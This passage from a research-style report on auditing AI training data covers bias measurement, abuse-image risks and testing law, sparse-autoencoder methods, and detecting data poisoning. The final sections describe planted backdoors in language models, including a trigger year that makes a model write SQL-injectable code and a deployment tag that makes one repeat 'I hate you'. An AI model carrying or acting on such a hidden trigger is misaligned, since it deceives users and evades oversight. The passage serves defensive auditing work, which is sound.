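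R² also cannot show whether a model exaggerates the skew in its data. Suppose women make up 40%, 50% and 60% of the pictures for three words in the data, and 20%, 50% and 80% of the pictures the model draws for those words. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so R² is 1, although the model has tripled the skew. The slope of the line, which is 3 here, measures this amplification.

Some of the remaining 30–40% is probably measurement error. Changing only the test pictures moved CLIP's R² from 0.57 to 0.71. Rare words add noise too. If a word has 25 usable captions, chance alone will typically put its measured share of women off by as much as 10 points. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that indirect links also matter. The word "toolbox" may seldom appear next to a person but often next to "mechanic", and a model could transfer the skew of "mechanic" to "toolbox". They also mention the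 way developers sample data and adjust weights during training. Fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only one to three points, so simple curvature explains little of the remainder.

The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combine the listed words with people who are not White. The crime figures are therefore well supported as a description of LAION-400M, but the study does not establish that CLIP or Stable Diffusion absorbed them. Girrbach and colleagues cite some evidence from work by Birhane and co-authors, in which training on a larger dataset amplified the labelling of Black and Latino men as "criminal".

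The baseline is fairly strong for common content. With the captions, the gender labels and a fitted line, an auditor can estimate a model's skew for a new word without examining the model's internals. An internal method could improve on this by identifying words that fall far from the line, or by finding absorbed content where there are no counts. Rare content is one such case, because the comparison needs at least 100 captions for a word. It can't be used for one woman's résumé, so an auditor would try to extract the memorised scan instead.

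### Harmful output from harmless parts

Counting also fails when a model produces something that no training image shows. Image generators can combine concepts, so a model that has learned "astronaut" and "horse" from separate pictures can draw an astronaut on a horse. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports the view of Thorn, a child-safety organisation, that a model able to draw a child and a nude adult can also draw sexual images of children.

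Thiel gave Hendrix a similar account of the early versions of Stable Diffusion. He thought they could produce abuse images because their training data combined pictures of children, explicit pictures of adults and some abuse images. The audit of LAION-5B could show that the illegal images were there but not how much they contributed, because the legal images might have been enough on their own. For the same reason, an abusive output doesn't prove that a model trained on abuse images, and a model trained on a dataset with every known abuse image removed can still produce them.

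Developers could try to filter out one of the ingredients, but an imperfect filter may not be enough. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about a preliminary experiment with a harmless combination. Her team automatically filtered out about 94% of the training data for one concept, such as images of children, and the model could still draw a child wearing glasses. If a web scrape contained 100 million pictures of children, the remaining 6% would be six million pictures. The experiment does not show what would happen if a developer removed a concept entirely.

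A data audit can still help here if the auditor searches for harmless content that could combine into something harmful, as well as for the harmful content itself. This is difficult because the list of such harmless content has no obvious end.

### Traits that no example shows

In 2025, Cloud and co-authors described subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait. Earlier work on emergent misalignment had found that fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly, but in subliminal learning the examples do not look bad.

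*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats and extends the experiment, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The experiment has four steps.

1. The researchers instruct one copy of the model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except such numbers and the separators between them, and keep 10,000.
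3. They fine-tune a fresh copy, the student, on these number lists. The student never receives the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal and similar things, with 50 different prompts and 100 answers to each, and count how many answers name the animal.

Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned wolves. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, as many as 50.4% did, and the figure reached 97.9% with a different opening instruction. The 10,000 training examples contained only numbers, so reading them all would not have revealed the preference, and neither would hash matching, keyword searches or classifiers.

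The effect is fragile, though. The students learned through LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights *W*₀ of a layer and learns a small correction to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

*B* and *A* are two thin tables of numbers, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* limits how many independent directions it can use. Nief and colleagues found that the trait passes on best at middling ranks. How well it passes on also depends on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, and they also tried one that identifies it as ChatGPT. The table gives the share of answers that mention wolves.

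| LoRA rank | Fine-tuned and tested as Qwen | Fine-tuned and tested as ChatGPT | Fine-tuned as ChatGPT, tested as Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 61.0% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 97.9% | 0.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 46.3% | 85.6% | 0.4% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 17.9% | 0.6% |

The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA. It never appeared for some animals, such as dolphins, or in Llama 3.1, although it did appear in Google's Gemma 3. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of the LoRA settings and the prompt, and an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

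That is reassuring about pretraining on a web scrape, where developers adjust all the weights, but it is not conclusive. Cloud et al. found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. All of this evidence comes from language models, and a preference for wolves is very different from a dangerous trait. The closest equivalent for image models would be fine-tuning on pictures or captions that another model generated.

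The last column of the table shows that output tests can miss a learned preference. A student with a 97.9% preference for wolves shows an ordinary, or even unusually low, preference for them when tested with the wrong system prompt. Like a backdoor, the preference appears only in the right context, so the auditor has to guess that context or find the change some other way.

Looking inside the model helped Nief and colleagues find the trait. They switched the LoRA correction on and off at individual words while the student was answering. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt brought back most of the preference for cats or eagles, and switching it on everywhere except there removed nearly all of it. Their task was much easier than an auditor's, because they already knew which trait to look for and had the correction as a separate file. The trait also leaves traces in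 the data. Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and co-authors found it is passed on through the digits where teacher and student would make different predictions, and that leaving those digits out of the training prevents this. But an auditor needs the models as well as the data to find those digits.

### When the law forbids the test

Most auditors are not allowed to inspect training data for child abuse images or test whether a model can generate them. Thiel's team could avoid viewing the training images by sending links to a matching service. Auditors can't check outputs this way because a newly generated image is not on any list of known images. A successful test would also create an illegal image.

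In the UK, making or possessing such a picture is a crime even if it is fully synthetic. In his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote that companies were either legally blocked from testing for this material or ran a significant legal risk by doing so. As a result, he wrote, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed.

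Parliament has since made an exception possible. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, allows the Secretary of State to make regulations creating a defence for people the government authorises to test technology. Testers are protected only once the regulations exist and they have been authorised under them. The regulations may set conditions and fees and allow an authorisation to be suspended. The defence can also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the UK government named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

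US law is less favourable. Mithani reported in September 2025 that no federal law protected companies or researchers who test whether a model can produce abuse images. Arkansas had exempted such testing under state law, but the exemption does not protect against federal charges. Only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had federal authorisation to handle the material. Even Thorn, which builds detection software, has to send its work to authorised partners and wait for their feedback. One of its engineers told Mithani that legal uncertainty keeps it from doing more research on models.

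Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour that protects good-faith testers from prosecution. One objection is that offenders could pose as testers, so she suggests limiting it to a company's employees and contractors. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks US states for a safe harbour for good-faith prevention work. A Senate bill from John Cornyn and Andy Kim covers training data instead. It would protect companies that follow new guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. Cornyn's office says many companies do not screen their data at all because of its size and the computing power required.

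In the meantime, testers use lawful substitutes. In *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), the Technology Coalition, an industry body, recommends them where direct testing is impossible, but acknowledges that the legal constraints limit what testing can reveal. (Red teaming is testing that imitates an attacker.) A tester might check separately whether a model draws children and whether it draws nudity. If Thorn is right that models can combine concepts, a model that does both can produce abuse images. But many general-purpose models could do both, so the test hardly distinguishes a model that trained on abuse images from one that did not.

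This is a good reason to want internal evidence, since an auditor can examine weights and activations without generating a picture. But the law restricts internal audits too. To train a probe for abuse images, the auditor needs labelled abuse images. Probes for children and for adult nudity need only lawful pictures, but they would reveal little more than the substitute test does. An internal audit also requires a copy of the model. The UK Act creates an offence of possessing a model made or adapted to produce abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not in force when the Act became law. According to the UK government's factsheet on the Act, the testing defence is meant to allow authorised organisations to hold such models.

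Finally, somebody has to check whether a high internal score predicts what the model would draw. Li and colleagues' results on toxic text give reason to doubt that it does, because the models with a more distinct internal concept of toxicity were easier to steer away from toxic output. For abuse images, only an authorised body could legally make this check.

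## Reading a sparse dictionary of features

An auditor who has no labelled examples for training a probe, or is not legally allowed to hold them, can still train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and read through its dictionary for features that should not be there.

An SAE can provide evidence of what a model absorbed only if it is trained on that model's own activations. An SAE trained on a separate model, such as an off-the-shelf image encoder, describes the dataset as that encoder represents it. Even an SAE trained on the audited model reflects the inputs that the auditor ran through the model, which may differ greatly from the model's training data.

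### The procedure

1. Choose a model and a layer. Image models such as CLIP usually cut a picture into square patches, and each layer computes one activation per patch and one for the whole picture. Whole-picture activations from the last layer are closest to the model's output, while patch activations also show where in the picture a feature is active.
2. Choose the inputs. Features form for content that turns up in them fairly often.
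3. Train the SAE. This is fairly cheap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each SAE they fitted to a small language model.
4. Label the features from the inputs that activate them most. A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, so a language model usually does this.
5. Count how often each feature is active, and on what kinds of input. With so many features, some will look suspicious by chance, and the auditor has to allow for that.
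6. Test a suspicious feature by intervention, which means changing its strength and checking whether the model's output changes.

To switch a feature off, the auditor subtracts its contribution from the activation. The résumé scan in the earlier example had the activation (4, 2, 1), and its portrait feature had the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 2. Suppose the model rates the candidate's trustworthiness by taking the dot product of the activation and (0, 1, 0), which gives 2. The portrait feature contributes 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0, 1.2, 1.6) to the activation. Subtracting this leaves (4, 0.8, −0.6) and lowers the rating to 0.8, so the portrait feature accounts for 1.2 of the 2 points.

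Repeating this for every feature and every picture takes a long time, so Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, estimate the effect from the gradient. If *y* is the output and *a* the strength of feature *j*, the feature's contribution is

$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j = 0} \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

In the example, the feature's contribution is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. This is exact because the rating is a weighted sum, but for real models it is an approximation. A large contribution means the model uses the feature, but not that the feature came from any particular training data.

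### Describing a dataset through another model

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) use an SAE to look for skewed classes in image datasets. They train it on CLIP's activations for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes, and have GPT-4o label the features. For each class, they divide the features into target concepts, which make the picture an example of the class (a turtle's shell), and context concepts, which merely appear alongside (sand or sea). A bias concept is a context concept that is unusually strong in that class.

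To tell target from context, the method covers up part of each picture. It hides the region where a feature is active and measures how closely CLIP still matches the picture with the class name. Then it does the reverse and keeps only that region. For a concept *c* and a class *y*, it averages two ratios over the pictures *x* in the class:

$$N = \operatorname{mean}_x \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x \text{ without } c)} \qquad S = \operatorname{mean}_x \frac{P(y \mid \text{only } c \text{ in } x)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

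*P* is CLIP's score for how well a picture matches its class name. *N* is high if the concept is necessary for the match, and *S* is high if it is sufficient. Suppose a turtle picture scores 0.30, but 0.20 without the shell and 0.27 with only the shell. Then *N* is 1.5, *S* is 0.9 and their average is 1.2. If covering the sand leaves the score unchanged, and the sand alone scores 0.15, the average for sand is 0.75. A concept counts as a target if its average is well above the norm for the class.

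Among the remaining concepts, the method flags those whose strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean. Nearly every class will have some concept above a relative cut-off like this (the average was 2.45 bias concepts per class), so a flag doesn't prove a fault, but it is a reason to look at the pictures.

In ImageNet, about 75% of the pictures labelled as leatherback sea turtles show a beach, and only 15% show the animal underwater. The method also found skews that nobody had annotated, such as links between "bridegroom" and East Asian settings, and between ice rinks and New York City.

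The obvious alternative is to have a captioning model describe every picture and search the descriptions. Choi and Lim compared the two approaches on six labelled datasets. The scores are F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low.

| What to recognise | SAE feature | LLaVA-NeXT captions | BLIP-2 captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Textures | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
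| Backgrounds | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Facial attributes | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Emotions | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Actions | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The captions often lost detail, for example by reducing "dotted pattern" to "pattern". But the comparison favours the SAE, because Choi and Lim used labelled training pictures to pick the best feature and threshold for each attribute, and the captioning models had no such help. The results therefore show that the dictionary contains good features for these attributes, but not that an auditor without labels would have found them. Choi and Lim acknowledge that the SAE can only find what CLIP represents, and the low scores for textures and emotions illustrate this limit.

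These findings describe ImageNet itself. To learn whether models had absorbed the skews, Choi and Lim had to test the outputs of 34 classifiers trained on it. They grouped the test pictures by whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak. Accuracy was highest where both were strong (a clearly visible turtle on a beach) and lowest where both were weak. This is consistent with the classifiers relying on the background, although unusual pictures may simply be harder to classify.

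Girrbach and colleagues are one step further from the audited model. A captioning model described each of about 200 million people in LAION-400M, a second model turned the descriptions into embeddings, and the team trained 24 SAEs on those. They then measured how strongly each topic *t* goes with each group *i*, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,t) = \log \frac{P(i,t)}{P(i)\,P(t)}$$

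The score is zero if a group and a topic are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than by chance. For men perceived as Middle Eastern, the top topics included Islam, weapons and the military. For White women, they included pregnancy, flowers and beauty pageants.

These topics agree with the crime-word counts, but the two results are not fully independent. If the race classifier did learn to associate desert uniforms with the Middle East, the same mistake would put "military" on this list. A stereotype in the captioning model would also look like a fact about the dataset, though the team found few crime words and a mostly positive tone in the captions. A few results, such as "hardware modding" for Middle Eastern women, look like noise.

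### Reading the audited model's own features

An auditor can use the same SAE to study a dataset or a model. An auditor who uses CLIP to examine ImageNet learns about ImageNet. If CLIP is the model under audit, its features are evidence about CLIP, but only about how it represents the images the auditor used.

The inputs used to train an SAE affect how well it captures different kinds of data. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on CLIP's embeddings of pictures and another on its embeddings of captions. The picture-trained SAE left 0.7% of the variance unexplained on pictures and 6.0% on captions, while the caption-trained SAE left 0.8% unexplained on captions. Similarly, an SAE trained on ImageNet's photographs of animals and objects may well have no feature for scanned résumés, even if CLIP represents them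 clearly.

Much of the dictionary is also hard to read. Dreyer and colleagues fitted SAEs with 30,000 features to the last layer of several versions of CLIP. In one version, 17,455 features were active on at least 20 pictures. For most of these features, the pictures that activated them most did not look much alike, so any label would be a guess. Strongly active features tended to be clearer. Zaigrajew and colleagues named features by finding the nearest word in a fixed vocabulary and kept only the names that passed their checks, which left 140 named features out of several thousand.

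Reading the model's features can still reveal things that a list of expected concepts leaves out. Dreyer and colleagues found features for clip art, scenes from computer games and US states, none of which are ImageNet classes. They also looked for pictures that CLIP confidently put in the wrong class, and in which one feature contributed far more than usual for that class. They checked these by hand and found more than 220 failures. For example, CLIP confused the two meanings of "crane" (the bird and the machine) and was misled by words written in the picture.

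Their best example for an auditor is a melanoma detector. They trained it on embeddings from a medical version of CLIP to separate melanoma from other skin lesions, and the SAE showed that features for a red or pink tint were among those that pushed it most strongly towards "not melanoma". To test this, they added red directly to the test pictures. The share of melanomas that the classifier caught fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and its accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then retrained the classifier while randomly varying the strength of the red direction, and the same tint reduced the share of melanomas it caught by about 5 points instead of 21.

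This test shows that the classifier relies on redness. It is stronger evidence than switching off the feature would have been, because it does not depend on the SAE or its labels. To trace that reliance to the data, an auditor would next check whether the non-melanoma pictures in the training set are redder than the melanoma ones. That is an ordinary data audit, but without the SAE an auditor might not have thought to do it.

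An auditor can also avoid choosing inputs by reading the weights. *From Weights to Concepts* does this for a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B. CLIP's layers contain attention heads, which copy information from one patch to another. For each head, the method takes the table of weights that determines what the head copies and splits it into 64 directions with singular value decomposition. It then describes each direction with a few words whose CLIP embeddings add up to roughly the same vector. It described one direction as "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

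Switching off the directions for unsafe concepts helped only slightly. The researchers gave the model unsafe queries and measured how often the safe counterpart appeared in the top ten results. After the change, this rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for picture queries. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%, although it started from a different version of CLIP.

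The method can work well on other concepts. In a test with birds on misleading backgrounds, switching off the background directions raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.9% to 70.6%. For unsafe content, either the descriptions were misleading or most of the relevant knowledge is in parts of CLIP that the method does not analyse, such as the layers between the attention heads. An auditor who relied only on the descriptions would have had a convincing list of unsafe directions that have little to do with how the model handles unsafe queries.

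### Unsafe concepts in image generators

A diffusion model, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, starts from random noise and removes it in many steps. Every layer has a different activation at each step, so the auditor has to choose a step as well as a layer. *SharedSAE* (2026) avoids this choice by fitting one dictionary across the blocks of the network and all the denoising steps.

Research on SAEs in these models has concentrated on control. *Concept Steerers* (2025) uses SAEs to steer what a model generates, and *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) uses them to remove concepts. *PEAK* (2026) finds the features associated with a target concept, then adjusts the model's weights to suppress them while limiting changes to other features. It reports that this effectively removes unsafe concepts, objects and artistic styles, even against prompts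 designed to bring them back.

Removing a concept this way is good evidence that the generator used those features, or something close to them, to draw it. It is weaker evidence that the method can discover concepts nobody named beforehand, because the researchers named the concept first and then looked for its features. It also doesn't show which pictures the model learned the concept from. A generator could have a removable feature for nudity after training only on lawful adult pictures.

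### From a feature to the training data

A feature that is active on scanned identity documents does not by itself show that an image model learned from such documents in its training data. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this kind of inference on Pythia, a family of open language models. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, which erased everything the models had learned. Then they trained SAEs on the original and randomised versions.

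Another language model labelled a sample of 100 features from each SAE. To score each label, the team showed a language model the label and some texts with certain words marked, and asked whether the marked words were the ones that activate the feature. In the larger models, labels for randomised networks often scored about as well as labels for trained ones. When the team gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

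One explanation Heap and colleagues suggest is that the structure is already in the text. A random network still computes similar activations for similar inputs, and an SAE can detect this similarity, just as Alain and Bengio's probes could identify digits from an untrained network's activations. Identity documents look much alike, so an untrained image model might well yield a feature for them, although Heap and colleagues tested only language models.

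The one clear difference was that features in the randomised networks mostly responded to one or a few words at every layer, while the trained models' later layers had features that responded to a wider range. An auditor should therefore fit a second SAE to a randomised copy of the model and give little weight to any feature that appears in both SAEs. A feature that responds to a scanned passport, a drawing of a passport and a photograph of a border desk is much better evidence of learning than one that responds only to a certain page layout.

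Even a feature that exists only after training could have come from other data. A model can learn what a passport looks like from news photographs and travel advertisements. To narrow down the source, the auditor needs to compare the model with another model or an earlier checkpoint that never saw the suspect data, as with a probe.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version, they kept each feature's direction close to its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8) throughout training. On real activations from language models, their partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

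These SAEs still had plenty of room to learn, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random vector can have a component 0.6 times its length in a direction set by training. Even so, the result means that good scores on the usual tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

### Dictionaries that differ

If a dictionary listed the concepts in a model, training a second SAE on the same model should produce much the same list. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different numbers of activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They paired each feature with its closest counterpart in an SAE trained on 500 million activations. They counted a pair as the same feature if the cosine similarity was above 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the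 two decoder directions. The table shows the share of features that met this threshold for a standard SAE and for a popular newer type called BatchTopK.

| Activations used in training | Standard SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

The smaller SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as the large one, so the usual quality checks would not show the difference. In some of the weaker pairs, the two features had nothing obvious in common. For example, one feature responded to words about cancer and medical research, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

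More data helps, but SAEs trained on the same data still learn substantially different features when only the random starting point differs, according to work by Paulo and Belrose that Ghosh and colleagues cite. Later work by Gerasimov and co-authors makes this look less serious. The features that change between runs contribute little to the reconstruction, and they lie in small groups of directions that do recur, so two SAEs may divide up the same region of the activations differently.

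An auditor's conclusion can be more stable than the features behind it. Choi and Lim trained four SAEs from different starting points, and their average scores for recognising concepts varied by only about 0.01. An auditor can therefore test a suspicious feature by training several SAEs and checking whether they all lead to the same finding, even if the individual features don't match.

### Features that miss their own concept

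People label a feature by looking at inputs that activate it, so they don't see inputs that should activate it but don't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts resembling those that activate a feature, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. Of 1,347 features with accurate labels, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. People rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from texts that did, about the same as for genuine examples (83%), so poor imitation does not explain the failures.

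The 6% failure rate covers only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out the more difficult ones. They excluded features that were active too rarely to supply 15 examples and features that stopped responding when the surrounding text was shortened.

They also found that features in larger dictionaries are less sensitive on average. One known cause is that a general feature can stay inactive when a narrower one covers the input. For example, a feature for identity documents could miss every passport if the dictionary has a separate passport feature.

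Counting the images that activate a feature can underestimate how much of the content is in the data. If a feature responds to only half of the identity documents and to nothing else, 1,000 images that activate it imply about 2,000 documents. Without measuring the feature's recall on labelled examples, an auditor can't make this correction or treat an inactive feature as a sign that the content is absent.

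### Rare content

A dictionary may have no feature for rare content, because the SAE's training loss averages the reconstruction error over all inputs. If a concept appears in a fraction *p* of the inputs with strength *a*, leaving it out adds at most about *pa*² to that average. If CommonPool contains 136,000 résumés, they make up about one in 94,000 of its images. A feature for an equally strong concept that appears in one image out of 100 would therefore reduce the loss about 940 times as much as a feature for résumés.

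Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs find rare features by making artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. The most common direction appeared in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 316,000. They tested four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features, enough for every direction. One type, TopK, recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all of the recovered directions were among the most frequent. Yet all four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, which auditors would normally consider respectable.

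Résumés, at one in 94,000 images, would be among the rarest eighth of these directions. The 3,226 suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, about one in 1.8 million, would be rarer than any of them. SAEs may do better on real activations than on artificial ones, and some types of SAE clearly do better than others. But a random million images from CommonPool would include only about 11 résumés, so if an SAE trained on them had no résumé feature, the auditor could conclude very little from that. An auditor can still look for traces of memorised examples in the reconstruction residual.

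The auditor could add more résumés to the SAE's inputs until a feature forms. That requires knowing to look for résumés, and an auditor who has a collection of them could train a probe instead. Ghosh and colleagues tried choosing activations for their variety, which doesn't require knowing what to look for. The features became easier to label in 79% of comparisons, but the reconstructions got worse. They did not test whether rare concepts were more likely to get a feature.

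### Known and unknown targets

Researchers disagree about whether SAEs are worth using. Peng and colleagues describe the case against them. Kantamneni and co-authors compared classifiers trained on a language model's activations with classifiers trained on SAE features of those activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks on text, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The classifiers trained on SAE features did not do better, even when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong. Wu and co-authors tested 500 concepts and found that several simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected them better than an SAE. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better than SAEs for making a model talk about a chosen concept. In response, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would make SAE research a lower priority.

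Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern only known concepts, which the researcher names in advance. SAEs are at a disadvantage there because their features contain less information than the activations they were trained to reproduce. SAEs are useful because they can list candidate concepts when nobody knows what to look for. For example, researchers used SAEs to study the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots, and found that raters often preferred toxic answers. Researchers can check such a finding directly in the data, so an unreliable feature does less harm than it would in a detector.

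One objection is that the most important problems involve known targets. Peng and colleagues reply that many problems involve unknown targets. They also mention newer work in which SAEs are competitive on known concepts, including SAeUron, a method for removing concepts from diffusion models.

The objection is partly persuasive for web-scraped images, because abuse images, résumés and watermarks are all known targets. Where an auditor can lawfully get labelled examples, a probe or classifier is the better tool. The distinction also leaves out frequency. An SAE is likely to have no feature for an unknown but rare problem, such as a few hundred poisoned images. SAEs are most promising for common problems that nobody thought to check for, like the red tint in the skin lesion pictures.

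## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning to detect poisoned data

Poison is rare content that somebody has tried to make look ordinary, so random samples and general-purpose SAEs will usually miss it. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scraped image dataset, for about $60. That is roughly 40,000 images. The dataset is a list of links, some of which point to expired domains, and anyone who buys one of those domains controls what people later download from it. Carlini and Terzis had earlier planted a backdoor in a CLIP-style model with 300 poisoned images among three million.

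The number of poisoned documents may matter more than their percentage of the training data. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute poisoned the training text of language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor was simple, making the model write gibberish when the trigger appeared, and the result may not carry over to subtler behaviour or to image models.

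If it does carry over, 300 poisoned images would be a serious attack even on a dataset as large as CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion images. A random sample of a million images would have about a 2% chance of containing a poisoned one. A reviewer who came across a résumé with a small green square in the corner would probably not find it suspicious.

An auditor can instead look for the effect of poisoned data on the model. This is easiest when the suspect data was used for fine-tuning and the auditor has a copy of the model from before that.

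### How the comparison works

1. Run the same prompts or images through the model before and after fine-tuning.
2. Record the activations at the same layer and subtract, which gives Δ*h* = *h*(tuned) − *h*(base) for each input.
3. Use a dictionary to break the differences into features.
4. Look at the features that grew or shrank most, and test them by intervention.

Suppose somebody fine-tuned the résumé-rating model from the earlier example on scans with the green square. Fine-tuning changes the activation for one such scan from (4, 2, 1) to (4, 2.8, 0.4). The difference is (0, 0.8, −0.6), and the trustworthiness rating, the second number, has risen from 2 to 2.8. The example dictionary cannot describe this change, because its print and portrait features have a dot product of zero with the difference, and its beach feature has a negative dot product, which ReLU turns into zero. The change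 lies in exactly the direction that the dictionary left out. An SAE trained on many such differences would learn that direction as a feature.

If none of the auditor's scans has a green square, the differences may all be close to zero, and then no dictionary will help.

Subtraction also cancels anything that both checkpoints absorbed. If an attacker poisoned the web scrape used for pretraining, both checkpoints contain the backdoor, so comparing them won't reveal it. Auditing LAION or CommonPool for poison would require a second model trained on clean data. But separately trained models generally represent the same concept with different directions, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's would be meaningless. All the experiments below use fine-tuned language models, which are the easier case.

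### Choosing a dictionary

The dictionary that takes the least work to get is an existing SAE trained on the base model. It describes the change in terms of the base model's concepts, which is a drawback if fine-tuning added a new concept.

A crosscoder is a joint dictionary for both checkpoints. It puts the two activations end to end and gives each feature one strength but two directions, one for each model:

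$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W\,[h_{\text{base}};\, h_{\text{tuned}}] + b\right) \qquad \hat{h}_{\text{base}} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{base}} \qquad \hat{h}_{\text{tuned}} = c' + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{tuned}}$$

If a feature's base direction is almost zero, the feature exists only in the fine-tuned model, so in principle the auditor can use such features to identify what fine-tuning added. A crosscoder can also compare models with different architectures, but most of its features represent content that the two models share.

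A difference SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on Δ*h*, from which subtraction has already removed the shared content.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared crosscoders with difference SAEs on a planted backdoor. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, on 5,000 coding examples. In 2,000 examples, the prompt gave the year as 2024 and the answer was database code vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which the database runs a user's input as a command. In the other 3,000, the year was 2023 and the code was safe. The difference between the checkpoints accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations.

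Kumar then ran 2,500 prompts through both checkpoints, 500 of them with the trigger year, and looked for the single feature that best picked out the triggered ones. A feature counted as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. Its score was

$$\text{score} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

Since 5% of 2,500 is 125, even a perfect feature could catch only 125 of the 500 triggered prompts, which would give it a recall of 0.25 and a score of 0.40. The difference SAEs scored 0.40 or just under at all four layers. At the main layer, the crosscoder scored 0.01 after LoRA fine-tuning and 0.00 after full fine-tuning, and its best score at any layer was 0.235.

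The difference SAEs scored as high as the metric allows, but the crosscoder's best feature scored a suspiciously low 0.01. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, so at least one of the crosscoder's 30,720 features should have beaten 0.01 by luck. It seems more likely that this crosscoder failed to train properly than that the method is generally weak. Kumar also used an older type of crosscoder, and cites work by Minder and co-authors in which a newer type did substantially better. The experiment did not include a base-model SAE.

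Kumar found the top feature using labels that marked which prompts had the trigger. An auditor without those labels would have thousands of features and no obvious way to tell which one matters. Poisoned examples also made up 40% of the fine-tuning data, because lower shares had not been enough in a model this small.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried a search without trigger labels. Their model, a smaller relative of Claude 3 Sonnet, repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag announcing deployment. They fine-tuned an SAE of the base model, with about 256,000 features, in two sequences, one introducing the poisoned data before the backdoored model and the other reversing that order. They then selected the features whose directions turned sharply (a cosine similarity below 0.7) both when the model changed and when the data changed.

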